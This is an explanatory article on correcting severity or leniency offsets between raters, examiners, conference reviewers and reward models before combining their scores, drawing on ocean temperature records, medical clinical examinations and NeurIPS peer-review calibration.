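# Correcting differences between raters or reward models before combining their scores

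## What it means to correct an offset before combining scores

When several people or computer models score the same kind of thing, some usually score consistently higher than others. A strict examiner, for example, marks the same performances lower than a generous colleague does. A rater's *offset* is the constant amount by which its scores are above or below other raters' scores on the same items. A "rater" here is any source of scores, human or not. Examiners call a downward offset *severity* and an upward one *leniency*. Correcting an offset means estimating it and subtracting it from the rater's scores before *pooling* them, which means combining them with other raters' scores into one score or training signal. *Calibration* is the broader term for mapping every rater's scores onto a common scale before pooling.

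The reasons for correcting an offset are easiest to see in physical measurement, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Sailors used to measure sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water, and later crews measured the water entering the engine room. *A Dynamically Consistent ENsemble of Temperature at the Earth surface since 1850* explains that bucket readings were mostly too cold, because wind evaporated some of the water, and engine-room readings were too warm, because the engine heated it. Buoys have since taken over much of the work. In *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records*, Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2017) estimate that modern ship readings are about 0.12°C warmer than those of buoys. That difference would have little effect on the trend if the mix of instruments had stayed the same, but ships supplied 80 per cent of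 the measurements in 1990 and buoys supplied 80 per cent in 2015. Moving 60 per cent of the readings to an instrument that reads 0.12°C lower reduces the average by about 0.07°C over those 25 years, or roughly 0.03°C per decade, even if the sea's temperature stays the same.

When the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration revised its record to allow for the difference, its estimate of warming from 1997 to 2015 rose from 0.07°C to 0.12°C per decade. The revision also changed other adjustments to the ship readings, so the offset does not account for the whole rise. Hausfather and colleagues found that the revised record agreed with one series built from buoy data alone and with others built from satellite data, and that the old record had been too cool.

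National measurement laboratories look for such differences by circulating a stable object for each laboratory to measure. An analyst then compares the results. Clare, Koo and Davies (2012), in *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares*, describe an exercise in which fifteen laboratories exchanged seven platinum resistance thermometers. The analyst can compare each laboratory's result with the value from a designated reference laboratory or with a consensus of the participants (*Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing*, 2020). A consensus can show which laboratories differ from the rest, but it doesn't establish that the rest are right.

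### The additive model

Behind these corrections stands a simple model:

score = quality of the item + offset of the rater + noise

The noise varies from score to score and averages zero. The offset stays the same for every item the rater scores, and the quality stays the same whoever scores the item. An analyst fits this model by finding the qualities and offsets that minimize the sum of the squared noise terms. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, trace this method to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed it for trials of crop treatments, and they apply it to panels that judge grant proposals, research and students' work. Examination researchers often use a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, which adds up ability, difficulty and severity on a log-odds scale.

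In language model training, the scores often come from a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgments to give each answer a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to these choices and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is about 73 per cent when the first scores one point higher. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) points out that the standard procedure pools many annotators' choices and drops the record of who made each one. Losing that record does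 less harm in comparisons, because a rater's offset raises both answers' scores equally and cancels. But adding a constant to every score also leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Offsets therefore matter again when people give numerical ratings or developers add up the outputs of several reward models.

### Three items and two raters

Suppose three items have true qualities of 5, 6 and 7. Rater A has an offset of +2 and scores items 1 and 2. Rater B has an offset of −1 and scores items 2 and 3. The scores have no noise.

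| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rater A's score | 7 | 8 | none |
| Rater B's score | none | 5 | 6 |
| Raw average | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Corrected through the shared item | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Each rater's own mean subtracted | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The raw averages put the items in exactly the wrong order. Item 1 comes first because only the generous rater saw it, and item 3 comes last because only the strict one did.

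Item 2 makes the correction possible because both raters scored it. A gave it 8 and B gave it 5, and since the item is the same, the gap of 3 must come from the raters. Splitting the gap evenly means subtracting 1.5 from each of A's scores and adding 1.5 to each of B's. Item 1 then has a score of 5.5, item 3 has 7.5, and item 2 has 6.5 from both raters. The order and spacing are right, but every value is half a point too high. This error is the average of the two true offsets, (2 − 1) / 2, and can't be determined from the scores alone.

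Some panels use a quicker remedy and subtract each rater's mean from that rater's scores. A's mean is 7.5 and B's is 5.5, so A's two scores become −0.5 and 0.5, and so do B's. Averaging the two scores for the shared item then puts the items in the right order, but items 1 and 3 are now one point apart instead of two. The missing point is the difference between the average quality of the items B saw (6.5) and those A saw (5.5). Subtracting the means removes that difference as if it were leniency. MacKay and colleagues object to the method because one rater's items may really be better than another's.

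Subtracting each rater's mean can also rank items in the wrong order if the assignments are slightly different. Suppose A still scores items of quality 5 and 6, giving them 7 and 8, but B scores two other items of quality 7 and 8, giving them 6 and 7. After the subtraction, A's better item has a score of 0.5 and B's worse item has −0.5, even though A's item has quality 6 and B's has quality 7.

### When scores can separate raters from items

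That last pair of raters has no item in common, so no method can determine from their scores alone whether B is strict. Their four scores fit equally well if B is strict and saw good items, or if B has the same standards as A and saw slightly worse ones. More scores without shared items would not help, because adding any amount to B's offset and subtracting it from the quality of all B's items leaves every predicted score unchanged.

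A *linked design* removes the ambiguity. This is an assignment in which shared items connect every rater to every other, directly or through a chain. If A and B share an item, and B and C share another, then A and C are comparable even though they never scored the same item. MacKay and colleagues draw the assignment as a graph, with a line from each assessor to each object that the assessor scored. They prove that a connected graph leaves exactly one constant undetermined, because adding the same number to all qualities and subtracting it from all offsets leaves the fit unchanged. A panel that splits into four unconnected groups leaves four such constants, and the scores then provide no basis for comparing the groups. The same rule applies to measurement laboratories, where Clare and colleagues require a sequence of overlapping measurements between any two of the circulating objects. On a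 larger scale, *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons* (2015) describes how laboratories that take part in both a regional and a global comparison link the two.

Two raters must be connected by shared items, directly or through a chain of other raters, before the difference between them can be estimated, but a connection alone doesn't make the estimate precise. The noise from every link in the chain adds up. If each link is a single item scored by both of the raters it connects, each further link adds the noise of two more scores to the estimated difference between the raters at the ends.

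Offsets can also be estimated by assigning items to raters at random. Each rater can then expect items of the same average quality, so a rater with a low mean is probably strict. Subtracting each rater's mean is fair on average, but the error in any one case can be large. Suppose item quality has a standard deviation of 1 and two raters each score ten items drawn at random. The average quality of their batches will typically differ by about 0.45, and subtracting the means removes this difference as if it were a difference in severity. With a hundred items each, the typical difference falls to 0.14. This problem doesn't arise when raters score the same items, because item quality cancels out of the comparison.

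Sometimes the information comes from outside the scores at hand. Organisers can include *anchor items*, which all raters score or which have a known reference score. They can also use what they already know about the raters. Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, suggest that a conference could learn its reviewers' habits from their reviews for other conferences, because each person writes so few reviews for any one conference.

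When every rater scores every item, the offsets don't need to be estimated to rank the items, because they shift every item's average by the same amount. This no longer holds if a rater misses some items. For example, if the harshest member of a panel is absent one afternoon, that afternoon's candidates gain an advantage. Offsets also matter when there is a fixed pass mark, even if every rater scores everyone, because a panel that is two points too severe on average fails people whom another panel would pass.

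Comparing raters cannot determine the remaining constant, because it cannot reveal a *shared bias*, an error that all raters make in the same direction. Subtracting one rater's score from another's removes the shared bias, so even perfect agreement is no evidence against it. In the example, the corrected scores would be the same if both raters had been ten points more generous and the analyst had set the average to the same value. In the convention Clare and colleagues describe, participants get a definite answer by agreeing that some weighted average of their offsets is zero. The weights can be equal, which amounts to a consensus, or one laboratory can carry all the weight and serve as the standard. Either choice fixes the numbers but doesn't show that the standard is right. Raters' errors are also not always independent. If one laboratory has calibrated part of its equipment at another,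 the two will share an error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Ocean temperature records probably contain an example. In *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024) reconstructed global temperature twice, once from ocean readings and once from land readings. The two agreed closely except between about 1900 and 1930, when the ocean version was on average 0.26°C colder. The cold period appears in three standard ocean datasets, so comparing them would not have revealed a problem. Measurement error became the most likely explanation only after comparison with land stations and natural records of past climate. Natural variability in climate models could not produce such a gap.

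A bias that all raters share distorts a ranking if it varies from item to item, but not if it is the same for every item. For example, if every rater overvalues long answers, those answers get pooled scores that are too high, and the raters' agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

### What an estimated offset costs

The offsets in the example were exact because the scores contained no noise. Now suppose B mistakenly gives the shared item 6 instead of 5. The gap shrinks from 3 to 2, and the correction for each rater shrinks from 1.5 to 1. The corrected values become 6, 7 and 7, so items 2 and 3 tie, and item 3 is only one point above item 1. The error on item 2 affects the comparison between items 1 and 3 because the correction is calculated from the two raters' scores for item 2.

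In this example, the correction removes an error of 3 points but doubles the variance of the noise. Comparing items 1 and 3 by their raw scores involves two noise terms, one for each score, while the corrected comparison involves four because it also uses both scores on item 2. If the noise in each score has variance σ², the correction reduces the expected squared error as long as 2σ² is less than 9, which means a standard deviation below about 2.1 points. With noisier raters, the uncorrected comparison has the smaller expected squared error.

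In one test by MacKay and colleagues, 15 simulated assessors scored 3,000 objects on a scale of 0 to 100. The assessors' offsets and the objects' true values both had a standard deviation of 15 points. With two assessors per object, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points. Fitting the additive model brought the error down to 6 points with two or three assessors per object, while plain averaging needed more than six. These conditions strongly favored correction, because the offsets were large and each assessor gave at least 400 scores, enough to estimate the offsets very well.

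The second test used adapted data from a university's grant competition, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal and about eight scores from each assessor. The fitted offsets ran from −20.7 to +14.6, and correcting for them replaced four of the ten proposals that plain averaging would have funded. The correction halved the unexplained variation, as one would expect when a model gains ten free parameters. In a comparison that penalises extra parameters, plain averaging came out very slightly ahead, but the margin was too small to decide anything, and the order of the models changed with the assumptions. The two methods were therefore about equally supported, even though they funded different proposals. MacKay and colleagues blame the design, and suspect that more than two assessors per proposal would have shown which model was right.

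Correcting in full and not correcting at all are the two ends of a range, and the best choice usually lies between them. Measure each rater's offset from the group average. Let T be the variance of the true offsets across raters, and let V be the sampling variance of the estimate for one rater, that is, how much the estimate would scatter if the rater scored fresh items under the same conditions. An analyst who subtracts only a fraction w of the estimated offset makes two errors. The part of the true offset that stays in the scores contributes (1 − w)²T to the expected squared error, and the noise in the estimate contributes w²V. Their sum is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

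−2(1 − w)T + 2wV = 0, which gives w = T / (T + V)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls less reliable estimates more strongly. Raj applies the standard formula to the individual annotators behind a reward model.

Suppose that offsets on a ten-point scale have a variance of 1, and that each comparison of a rater with the others on a shared item has noise with a variance of 4. For a rater with two comparisons, V = 4/2 = 2 and w = 1/3, so if the rater seems 1.5 points too generous, the analyst should subtract only 0.5. After sixteen comparisons, V = 0.25 and w = 0.8, and the analyst should subtract 1.2 for the same estimate. With two comparisons, the expected squared error is 1 with no correction, 2 with the full correction and 0.67 with the shrunken correction, so the full correction is worse than none. Under these assumptions,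 the full correction is better than none only when a rater has more than four comparisons.

The analyst also has to estimate T. The estimated offsets vary more than the true ones because they contain sampling noise, so Raj subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the estimates and sets the result to zero if it is negative. If the estimates have a variance of 3 and noise accounts for 2, T is 1. If noise accounts for all of the variance, w is zero and the scores don't change. The method corrects too little for a rater who is far harsher than everyone else but has given few scores, because it attributes too much of that rater's estimated offset to noise.

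### Four questions for each case

Whether correcting an offset helps depends on four questions about the raters. The first is whether they differ only by an additive offset. Raters can also differ in *slope*, meaning how far a rater's score moves when the quality of the item moves by one unit. One rater may spread the items over the whole scale while another keeps to the middle. The three-item example could not have revealed a difference in slope, because the additive model had four free numbers to fit four scores and would have fitted any scores the raters gave. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, prove that when slopes differ as well, linking two groups of reviewers takes two shared items instead of one, even without noise. In their noisy simulation, where reviewers' scores followed straight lines, plain averaging found 39 per cent of the best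 tenth of papers and their method found 80 per cent. On real homework that students had graded for one another, where the task was to pick out the better half, the figures were 80.9 and 82.2 per cent. One real dataset is weak evidence, but real raters, unlike the simulated ones, need not follow the model that the method assumes.

Whether the scores can identify the difference between raters or reward models depends on which of them scored which items, and on whether enough items were shared or randomly assigned to make the estimate better than no estimate.

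An offset can change over time, and an outdated correction can add error. The 0.12°C difference between ship and buoy readings reflects how ships now measure temperature, and a growing share of ships use sensors other than those at the engine intake. Human raters' standards also change.

Correcting an offset assumes that all raters are trying to measure the same quality, just as different instruments in a patch of sea all measure the temperature of the water. If rater A had instead scored the three items for originality and rater B for rigour, the gap of 3 on item 2 would reflect both the raters' difference in strictness and the fact that the item is more original than rigorous. We would then have no reason to apply the same gap to items 1 and 3, and the items would have no single true quality to list in the top row of the table.

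## Examiners in a clinical examination

Doctors who want to join the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the UK must pass a clinical examination, in which senior doctors watch them examine and talk to patients. Examiners traditionally call their severe colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes a 1974 analysis that identified one hawk. "Examiner X" had judged 367 candidates alongside ten different colleagues, and 46.3 per cent of those candidates passed, compared with 66.0 per cent of the others.

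That comparison is fair only if candidates were assigned to examiner X at random, which isn't always the case. Candidates at centres outside the UK pass less often than those in Britain, and the British examiners who travel to those centres are the most experienced ones. Their pass rates would therefore make them seem more severe than they are.

PACES, the version of the examination that the Colleges introduced in 2001, allows a better comparison. At five stations, candidates perform seven tasks, such as taking a patient's history or examining the heart. Two examiners watch each task together and mark it without conferring. Since both have seen the same candidate with the same patient, a consistent gap between their marks must come from the examiners.

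Because examiners change partners, these pairs also produce a linked design. The links took time to build up, because examiners at different centres rarely meet. When McManus and colleagues tried using only two consecutive sittings, the examiners split into 19 unconnected groups, but every set of three they tried was connected. Their full analysis covered nine sittings between June 2001 and March 2004, with 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks.

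### The many-facet Rasch model

PACES examiners choose one of four marks, Clear Fail, Fail, Pass or Clear Pass, which count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The additive model from the previous section fits such marks poorly, because it treats the steps between them as equal and can predict a mark above 4. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by adding up the influences on a scale of log-odds. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, give its standard form:

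log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability that the examiner gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark below it. B is the candidate's ability, D the difficulty of the station and C the severity of the examiner. F_k is the threshold for mark k, or how hard it is to move up to that mark from the one below. All four terms have the same unit, the logit, so one logit more severity has the same effect as one logit less ability. A "facet" is one kind of influence, here the candidate, the station or the examiner.

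In PACES, the thresholds were −1.39 for Fail, 0.00 for Pass and 1.30 for Clear Pass, and the examiners' severities had a standard deviation of 0.33. For a candidate with an ability of 0.7 at a station of average difficulty (D = 0), the log-odds of Pass against Fail with an average examiner are 0.7 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 0.7, so Pass is about twice as likely as Fail. If the examiner is one standard deviation more severe, the log-odds are 0.7 − 0.33 = 0.37, and Pass is 1.45 times as likely as Fail. The chance of each mark can be found by repeating the calculation for the other two steps and making the four probabilities add up to 1.

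| Mark | Average examiner (C = 0) | Severe examiner (C = 0.33) | Very severe examiner (C = 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Fail | 2.9% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Fail | 23.6% | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| Pass | 47.5% | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Clear Pass | 26.0% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Average mark | 2.97 | 2.76 | 2.54 |

The severe examiner lowers the chance of a Pass or better from 73.5 per cent with the average examiner to 63.3 per cent, and lowers the average mark by 0.21. Severity is a constant offset in logits, but its effect on marks depends on the candidate's ability. For a very strong candidate, with an ability of 3, the same examiner would lower the average mark by only 0.06, because that candidate still gets the top mark 79 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent with the average examiner.

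### What correction would have changed in PACES

Each PACES candidate receives 14 marks, so the total lies between 14 and 56, and the pass mark was 41. The candidate in the example would average 41.5 with average examiners, just above the pass mark. One severe examiner has a limited effect on the total because ten examiners contribute to it. If their severities are independent, with the standard deviation of 0.33, chance differences in which examiners a borderline candidate gets typically move the total by about one mark. McManus and colleagues put the standard error of a total near the pass mark at about three marks.

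The estimates of the examiners' severities were fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.19 logits for an examiner who had seen 50 candidates and 0.07 for one who had seen 400. Using the shrinkage formula from the previous section, an analyst would subtract about two-thirds of the estimated severity in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. The examiner's background would have been a poor substitute for these estimates, because severity had no significant relation to sex or age, and examiners who had seen more candidates were only slightly more severe (a correlation of 0.08).

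Differences between candidates accounted for 87 per cent of the systematic variance in marks, differences between examiners for 12 per cent and differences between stations for 1 per cent. Systematic variance is only the part that the model attributes to these three sources, so 12 per cent is not the examiners' share of all the variation in marks.

Examiners can matter much more than this. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 313,593 station scores from PLAB2, an examination for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the National Health Service. Only one examiner marks each station, but the 862 examiners and 390 stations recurred across 442 sittings, so he could separate their effects. Examiners accounted for 15.9 per cent of the variance in station scores, more than the 11.4 per cent due to candidates, while two-thirds was unexplained. If we leave out the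 unexplained part, as in the PACES figures, the examiners' share is 47 per cent. Much of the examiners' effect averages out over a candidate's 18 stations.

To see what correction would do to PACES results, McManus and colleagues recalculated every total as if all examiners had been equally severe and all stations equally hard. The corrected totals correlated at 0.991 with the raw ones. Even so, correction would have changed the result for 4.1 per cent of candidates, moving 263 from fail to pass and 156 from pass to fail. The pass rate would have risen from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent.

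The model fitted the examiners' marks well. For each examiner, the program McManus and colleagues used divides the actual scatter of marks around the model's predictions by the scatter expected if the model is right. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and the program's manual recommends caution above 2. Only three of the 1,259 examiners exceeded 2. The fit was worse for candidates, especially those of middling ability. McManus and colleagues suspect that some of these candidates were strong in one specialty and weak in another, which a single ability score cannot show.

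McManus and colleagues also warn that the model leaves out interactions, such as an examiner being severe only with certain candidates or at certain stations. With thousands of candidates and more than a thousand examiners, there would be far too many interactions to estimate. The figures for variance and reliability may therefore look better than they should. They think the estimates of severity are safe, because these are averages across all of an examiner's marks. But an examining body would apply the correction to individual candidates. Suppose an examiner is severe on average only because he marks down nervous candidates. Correcting for his average severity would give the nervous candidates too few marks back and give extra marks to confident candidates he had not marked down.

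### Linking examiners through filmed performances

Most medical schools can't rely on pairs of examiners who move from centre to centre. They instead use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students rotate through a series of stations with one examiner at each. Large schools run several circuits in parallel, so each group of examiners sees different students. The scores then can't show whether a group with a low average is severe or has seen weaker students (see the previous section).

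Peter Yeates and his colleagues at Keele University developed a remedy called *video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment* (VESCA). They film a few volunteer students at every station of the real examination and afterwards ask the examiners from every group to mark the same films from their own station. These films serve as anchor items. An analyst combines the film marks with the live marks to estimate how severe each group is and, if desired, adjusts the scores of all students, including those who were not filmed.

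Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, tried this in a 12-station examination with 113 students and eight groups of examiners. Each station was scored out of 27 points, and 73 of the 96 examiners marked four films each. After linking, the most severe group would have given a typical student 18.6 points per station and the most lenient group 20.5. The students' averages had a standard deviation of 1.43 points, so the 1.9-point gap between the two groups was larger than a typical difference between students.

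Adjustment changed students' average scores by a mean of 0.58 points and a maximum of 1.03. The change was at least 0.72 points, half the standard deviation, for 45 students (39.8 per cent). How many pass/fail results this would have changed depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 16.0, which every student reached on the raw scores, adjustment would have changed one result. With a pass mark of 18.7, it would have changed 18, or about one in six.

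*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) compared eight groups of examiners at two hospitals 37 miles apart. The examiners had marked 126 students at 16 stations. The groups' raw averages ranged from 20.23 to 21.39 points. After linking, the range widened to 1.85 points, or 6.9 per cent of the maximum score, and the order of the groups changed. Group 5 had given the lowest marks and seemed the most severe, but after linking it was the second most lenient. Group 1 went from second most lenient to second most severe. If the linked estimates are right, subtracting each group's mean would have raised the marks of students examined by a lenient group and lowered the marks of students examined by a severe one.

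Adjusting the scores moved 26.9 per cent of the students up or down the ranking by at least a tenth of the class, and one student fell 44 places. Only one student's result changed, from a pass to a fail, because few students were near the pass mark.

These estimates are less secure than those from 2021, because examiners marked only 47 per cent of the films they could have marked, and none at all at one station. Yeates and colleagues had already tested how much this matters in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, by deleting film marks from the 2021 data as if fewer examiners had taken part. With 60 or 70 per cent of examiners, the adjustments stayed close to the original ones. With 50 per cent, the correlation with adjustments based on more examiners fell as low as 0.29 in some trials. The 1.85-point gap is between two groups at the hospital where fewer examiners took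 part, so some of it may be noise.

Differences between medical schools may be larger. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners’ graduation-level OSCE judgements*, ran the same six stations at four schools, one in each nation of the UK, and asked all the examiners to mark films from the first school. The average mark for these films was 3.44 points higher at the most lenient school than at the most severe, a difference of 16.3 per cent of the scale, which runs from 6 to 27. With one pass mark for all four schools, adjusting the scores would have reduced failures at the most severe school from nine students to two and raised them at the most lenient from none to five. The examination was a voluntary practice one with 87 students, so the examiners may have marked differently than they would if graduation depended on the result.

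### When adjustment makes scores worse

Real examinations can't show whether adjusted scores are more accurate, because nobody knows the students' true scores. Yeates and McCray therefore simulated examinations in which they set the true scores. In their standard case, 60 students at two schools went through 12 stations, and 80 per cent of the examiners marked four films each. The simulated examiners differed in severity, and each mark also contained random error with a standard deviation of 2.35 points, based on the 2021 data. In some runs, one school had both stronger students and more severe examiners, which made the two schools' raw averages equal.

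| Difference in severity between schools (% of scale) | Average error of raw scores (points) | Average error of adjusted scores (points) | Students whose score became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The adjusted scores were equally accurate in all four cases, while the raw scores became less accurate as the differences between schools grew. Adjustment adds about the same amount of noise whether or not the schools differ, so, as in the previous section, it is worthwhile only when the offsets are large.

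More films and more examiners reduced the noise only slightly. When the schools did not differ, adjustment increased the average error by 22 per cent if half the examiners marked two films each, and reduced it by 6 per cent if all of them marked eight.

Yeates and McCray recommend that schools keep the raw scores and train the examiners when the difference is 5 to 10 per cent of the scale, and consider adjusting the scores when it is 10 to 20 per cent. This is more cautious than the average error would suggest. When the schools differed by 10 per cent, adjustment reduced that error by 44 per cent, but it made the scores of a quarter of the students less accurate. By their standard, the four-school examination would be a candidate for adjustment but the two-hospital examination would not. The two hospitals differed by only 0.36 points on average, and even the most extreme groups differed by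 1.85 points, or 8.8 per cent of the 21-point scale.

### The debate over adjusting marks

A body that adjusts marks has to tell some candidates that they failed despite reaching the pass mark, because their examiners were too generous according to a statistical model. McManus and colleagues point out that raw marks are much easier to defend. But raw marks are also unfair to some candidates. If the model was right, 263 PACES candidates failed because of the examiners they happened to meet. Yeates and colleagues argue in their two-hospital study that few educators would accept an outcome that depends on a student's circuit or location.

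McManus and colleagues suggest pairing severe examiners with lenient ones, so that each candidate is marked by both and the raw marks can be kept. The organisers would still need to estimate each examiner's severity, but an error in an estimate would only make a pair less balanced, not directly change a candidate's mark. McManus and colleagues are not sure that pairing is practical in a real examination, and it is impossible where only one examiner marks each station.

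Another objection is that adjusted marks are only as good as the model, which gives each examiner a single figure for severity. In *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, Homer (2023) compared examiners' detailed scores with the overall grades they gave. Differences in severity accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in scores. A further 7 per cent came from differences in how far apart examiners scored candidates with different grades. Correcting an offset doesn't remove this difference in slope.

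Analysts can respond by adding terms to the model. In *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, Uto, Tsuruta and colleagues (2024) gave each examiner a separate severity for every item on the marking sheet. They report that their model fit better and measured more accurately than the usual models. However, they had only five examiners and 30 dental students, and each extra term must be estimated from the same marks.

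Correction can also change the pass mark. At each station, many medical schools fit a line that predicts examiners' detailed scores from their overall grades, and take the predicted score for a borderline grade as the pass mark. When Homer repeated this calculation for PLAB2 with scores and grades corrected for differences between examiners, stations and sittings, the average pass mark fell from 46.8 to 43.7 per cent. He suspects that error in the raw scores flattens the line and sets the pass mark too high. Yeates and colleagues conclude more cautiously from his result that correction can falsely inflate pass rates. A body that adjusts its marks also has to decide whether to recalculate its pass mark.

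A school can instead allow for error by raising the pass mark. In the two-hospital examination, Keele added one standard error of measurement, the typical error in a candidate's total, to its pass mark. This protects patients by making a weak student less likely to pass because of lenient examiners, but it also makes a competent student who met severe examiners more likely to fail.

Training examiners better so that they agree would be preferable to any of these, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *Determining the influence of video based benchmarking* (2026), examiners practised on filmed performances to align their standards, but their overall variability did not change significantly. The examiners who started furthest from the rest did benefit. On a borderline performance, they were 3.0 points from the group's average afterwards, compared with 4.7 points for similar examiners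 who had not practised.

Training can also conflict with statistical correction. McManus and colleagues advise against telling hawks and doves about their tendencies if the organisers plan to adjust the marks, because the adjustment relies on examiners marking as they did before. Linking PACES examiners takes several sittings, so their severity must stay fairly stable over that time. For examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, severity estimates from the earlier and later sittings correlated at 0.60, about what one would expect if severity were stable and the estimates were imprecise.

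In the sittings that McManus and colleagues studied, the Colleges used raw marks to decide PACES results. The Keele researchers calculated adjusted scores to see what difference they would make, and in 2023 they advised against using them for real results until simulations had tested their accuracy. After those simulations, Yeates and McCray recommended that large examinations use the films mainly to monitor differences between sites, and consider adjusting scores only when the differences are large. To be able to adjust scores, a school would have to hold back its results for three or four weeks while examiners mark the films and analysts compare the marks.

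## Reviewers at machine-learning conferences

A reviewer at a machine-learning conference gives only about four scores, so the reviewer's severity is harder to estimate than that of a PACES examiner who has seen 400 candidates. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS (formerly abbreviated NIPS), ICML and ICLR. Usually at least three reviewers, themselves researchers, score each submitted paper. An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then uses the scores and written reviews to recommend acceptance or rejection.

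The number of papers submitted to NeurIPS more than tripled between 2021 and 2026, when it reached 30,709, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). Conferences divide the reviewing among thousands of people, and Ding and colleagues report that each usually reviews one to six papers. *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process* (2026) describes an experimental correction for reviewers' biases at another large conference, where 7,877 reviewers wrote 18,996 reviews, an average of 2.4 each.

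### The calibration at NeurIPS 2014

NeurIPS chairs have corrected scores for reviewers' offsets since at least 2005, using their own scripts. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the method they used as program chairs in 2014, when 1,474 reviewers gave about 6,000 scores to 1,678 papers on a scale of 1 to 10. They split each score into three parts:

score = shared quality of the paper + offset of the reviewer + individual opinion

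This is the additive model, but Cortes and Lawrence interpret the last term as the reviewer's own view of the paper, which the other reviewers don't share. Their corrected score therefore removes the offset and keeps that view. Because the model has more unknowns than scores, they assume each part follows a normal distribution and estimate its variance. This shrinks the estimated offsets of reviewers who have scored few papers.

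The fitted variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. Reviewers' offsets therefore had a standard deviation of about half a point and accounted for 9 per cent of the variance in a single score. Averaging reduces their effect further. If a paper has three reviewers with independent offsets and opinions, the share of the variance in their mean score that comes from shared quality is

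1.28 / (1.28 + (0.24 + 1.27)/3) = 0.72

If the chairs knew every offset exactly and subtracted it, the share would be

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The same improvement would come from leaving the scores alone and raising the number of reviews per paper from 3 to about 3.6.

Chairs don't know each reviewer's offset, and four scores are too few to estimate it well. If every reviewer scores four papers drawn at random, every paper has three reviewers, and no two reviewers share more than one paper, the fitted variances imply the following results.

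| What the chairs subtract from a reviewer's scores | Share of variance due to shared quality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The reviewer's own mean | 0.64 |
| The reviewer's average gap from the other reviewers of the same papers | 0.70 |
| One third of that gap | 0.73 |
| The true offset | 0.75 |

Both full corrections make the scores worse, and the shrunken one gains about one percentage point.

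### Why normalisation can do harm

John Langford, a program chair of ICML 2012, reported that his team had tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote this as a warning about corrections that rest on small samples. Langford's own explanation was that the papers assigned to different reviewers vary in quality much more than the reviewers vary in severity.

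The NeurIPS variances show how this could happen. Even if all reviewers were equally strict, the mean of a reviewer's four scores would have a variance of (1.28 + 1.27)/4 = 0.64, because some reviewers receive better papers than others or happen to like more of them. The offsets the chairs want to remove have a variance of only 0.24. Subtracting each reviewer's mean therefore penalises papers that were reviewed alongside good ones, and under these assumptions it helps only when each reviewer scores at least 12 papers.

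Small errors in scores matter because the chance of acceptance rises steeply with the average score. ICML 2012 used a four-point scale, and by Langford's count the chairs accepted about 48 per cent of papers that averaged 2.67 but only 8 per cent of those that averaged 2.33. Wrongly lowering one of three scores by one point moves a paper from 2.67 to 2.33. Langford doesn't say which methods his team tried or how much harm they did, so his remark doesn't show that a correction with well-chosen shrinkage would also have failed.

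Ding and colleagues suggest that chairs could get larger samples by using reviewers' scores from other conferences. But correcting scores can reveal who wrote a review. Suppose a conference publishes its scores and decisions, and it accepts a paper with a lukewarm score. Anyone who has narrowed the reviewer down to two people, one of them known to be strict, can infer that the strict one wrote the review. Ding and colleagues propose that the conference decide some cases, chosen at random, as if the other person had written the review. This hides the reviewer's identity better but makes the conference choose the worse paper more often.

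### Testing the model with two committees

Cortes and Lawrence also ran an experiment in 2014 that tested their model. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, dividing the reviewers between them at random. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed on 43, and each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees' mean corrected scores correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

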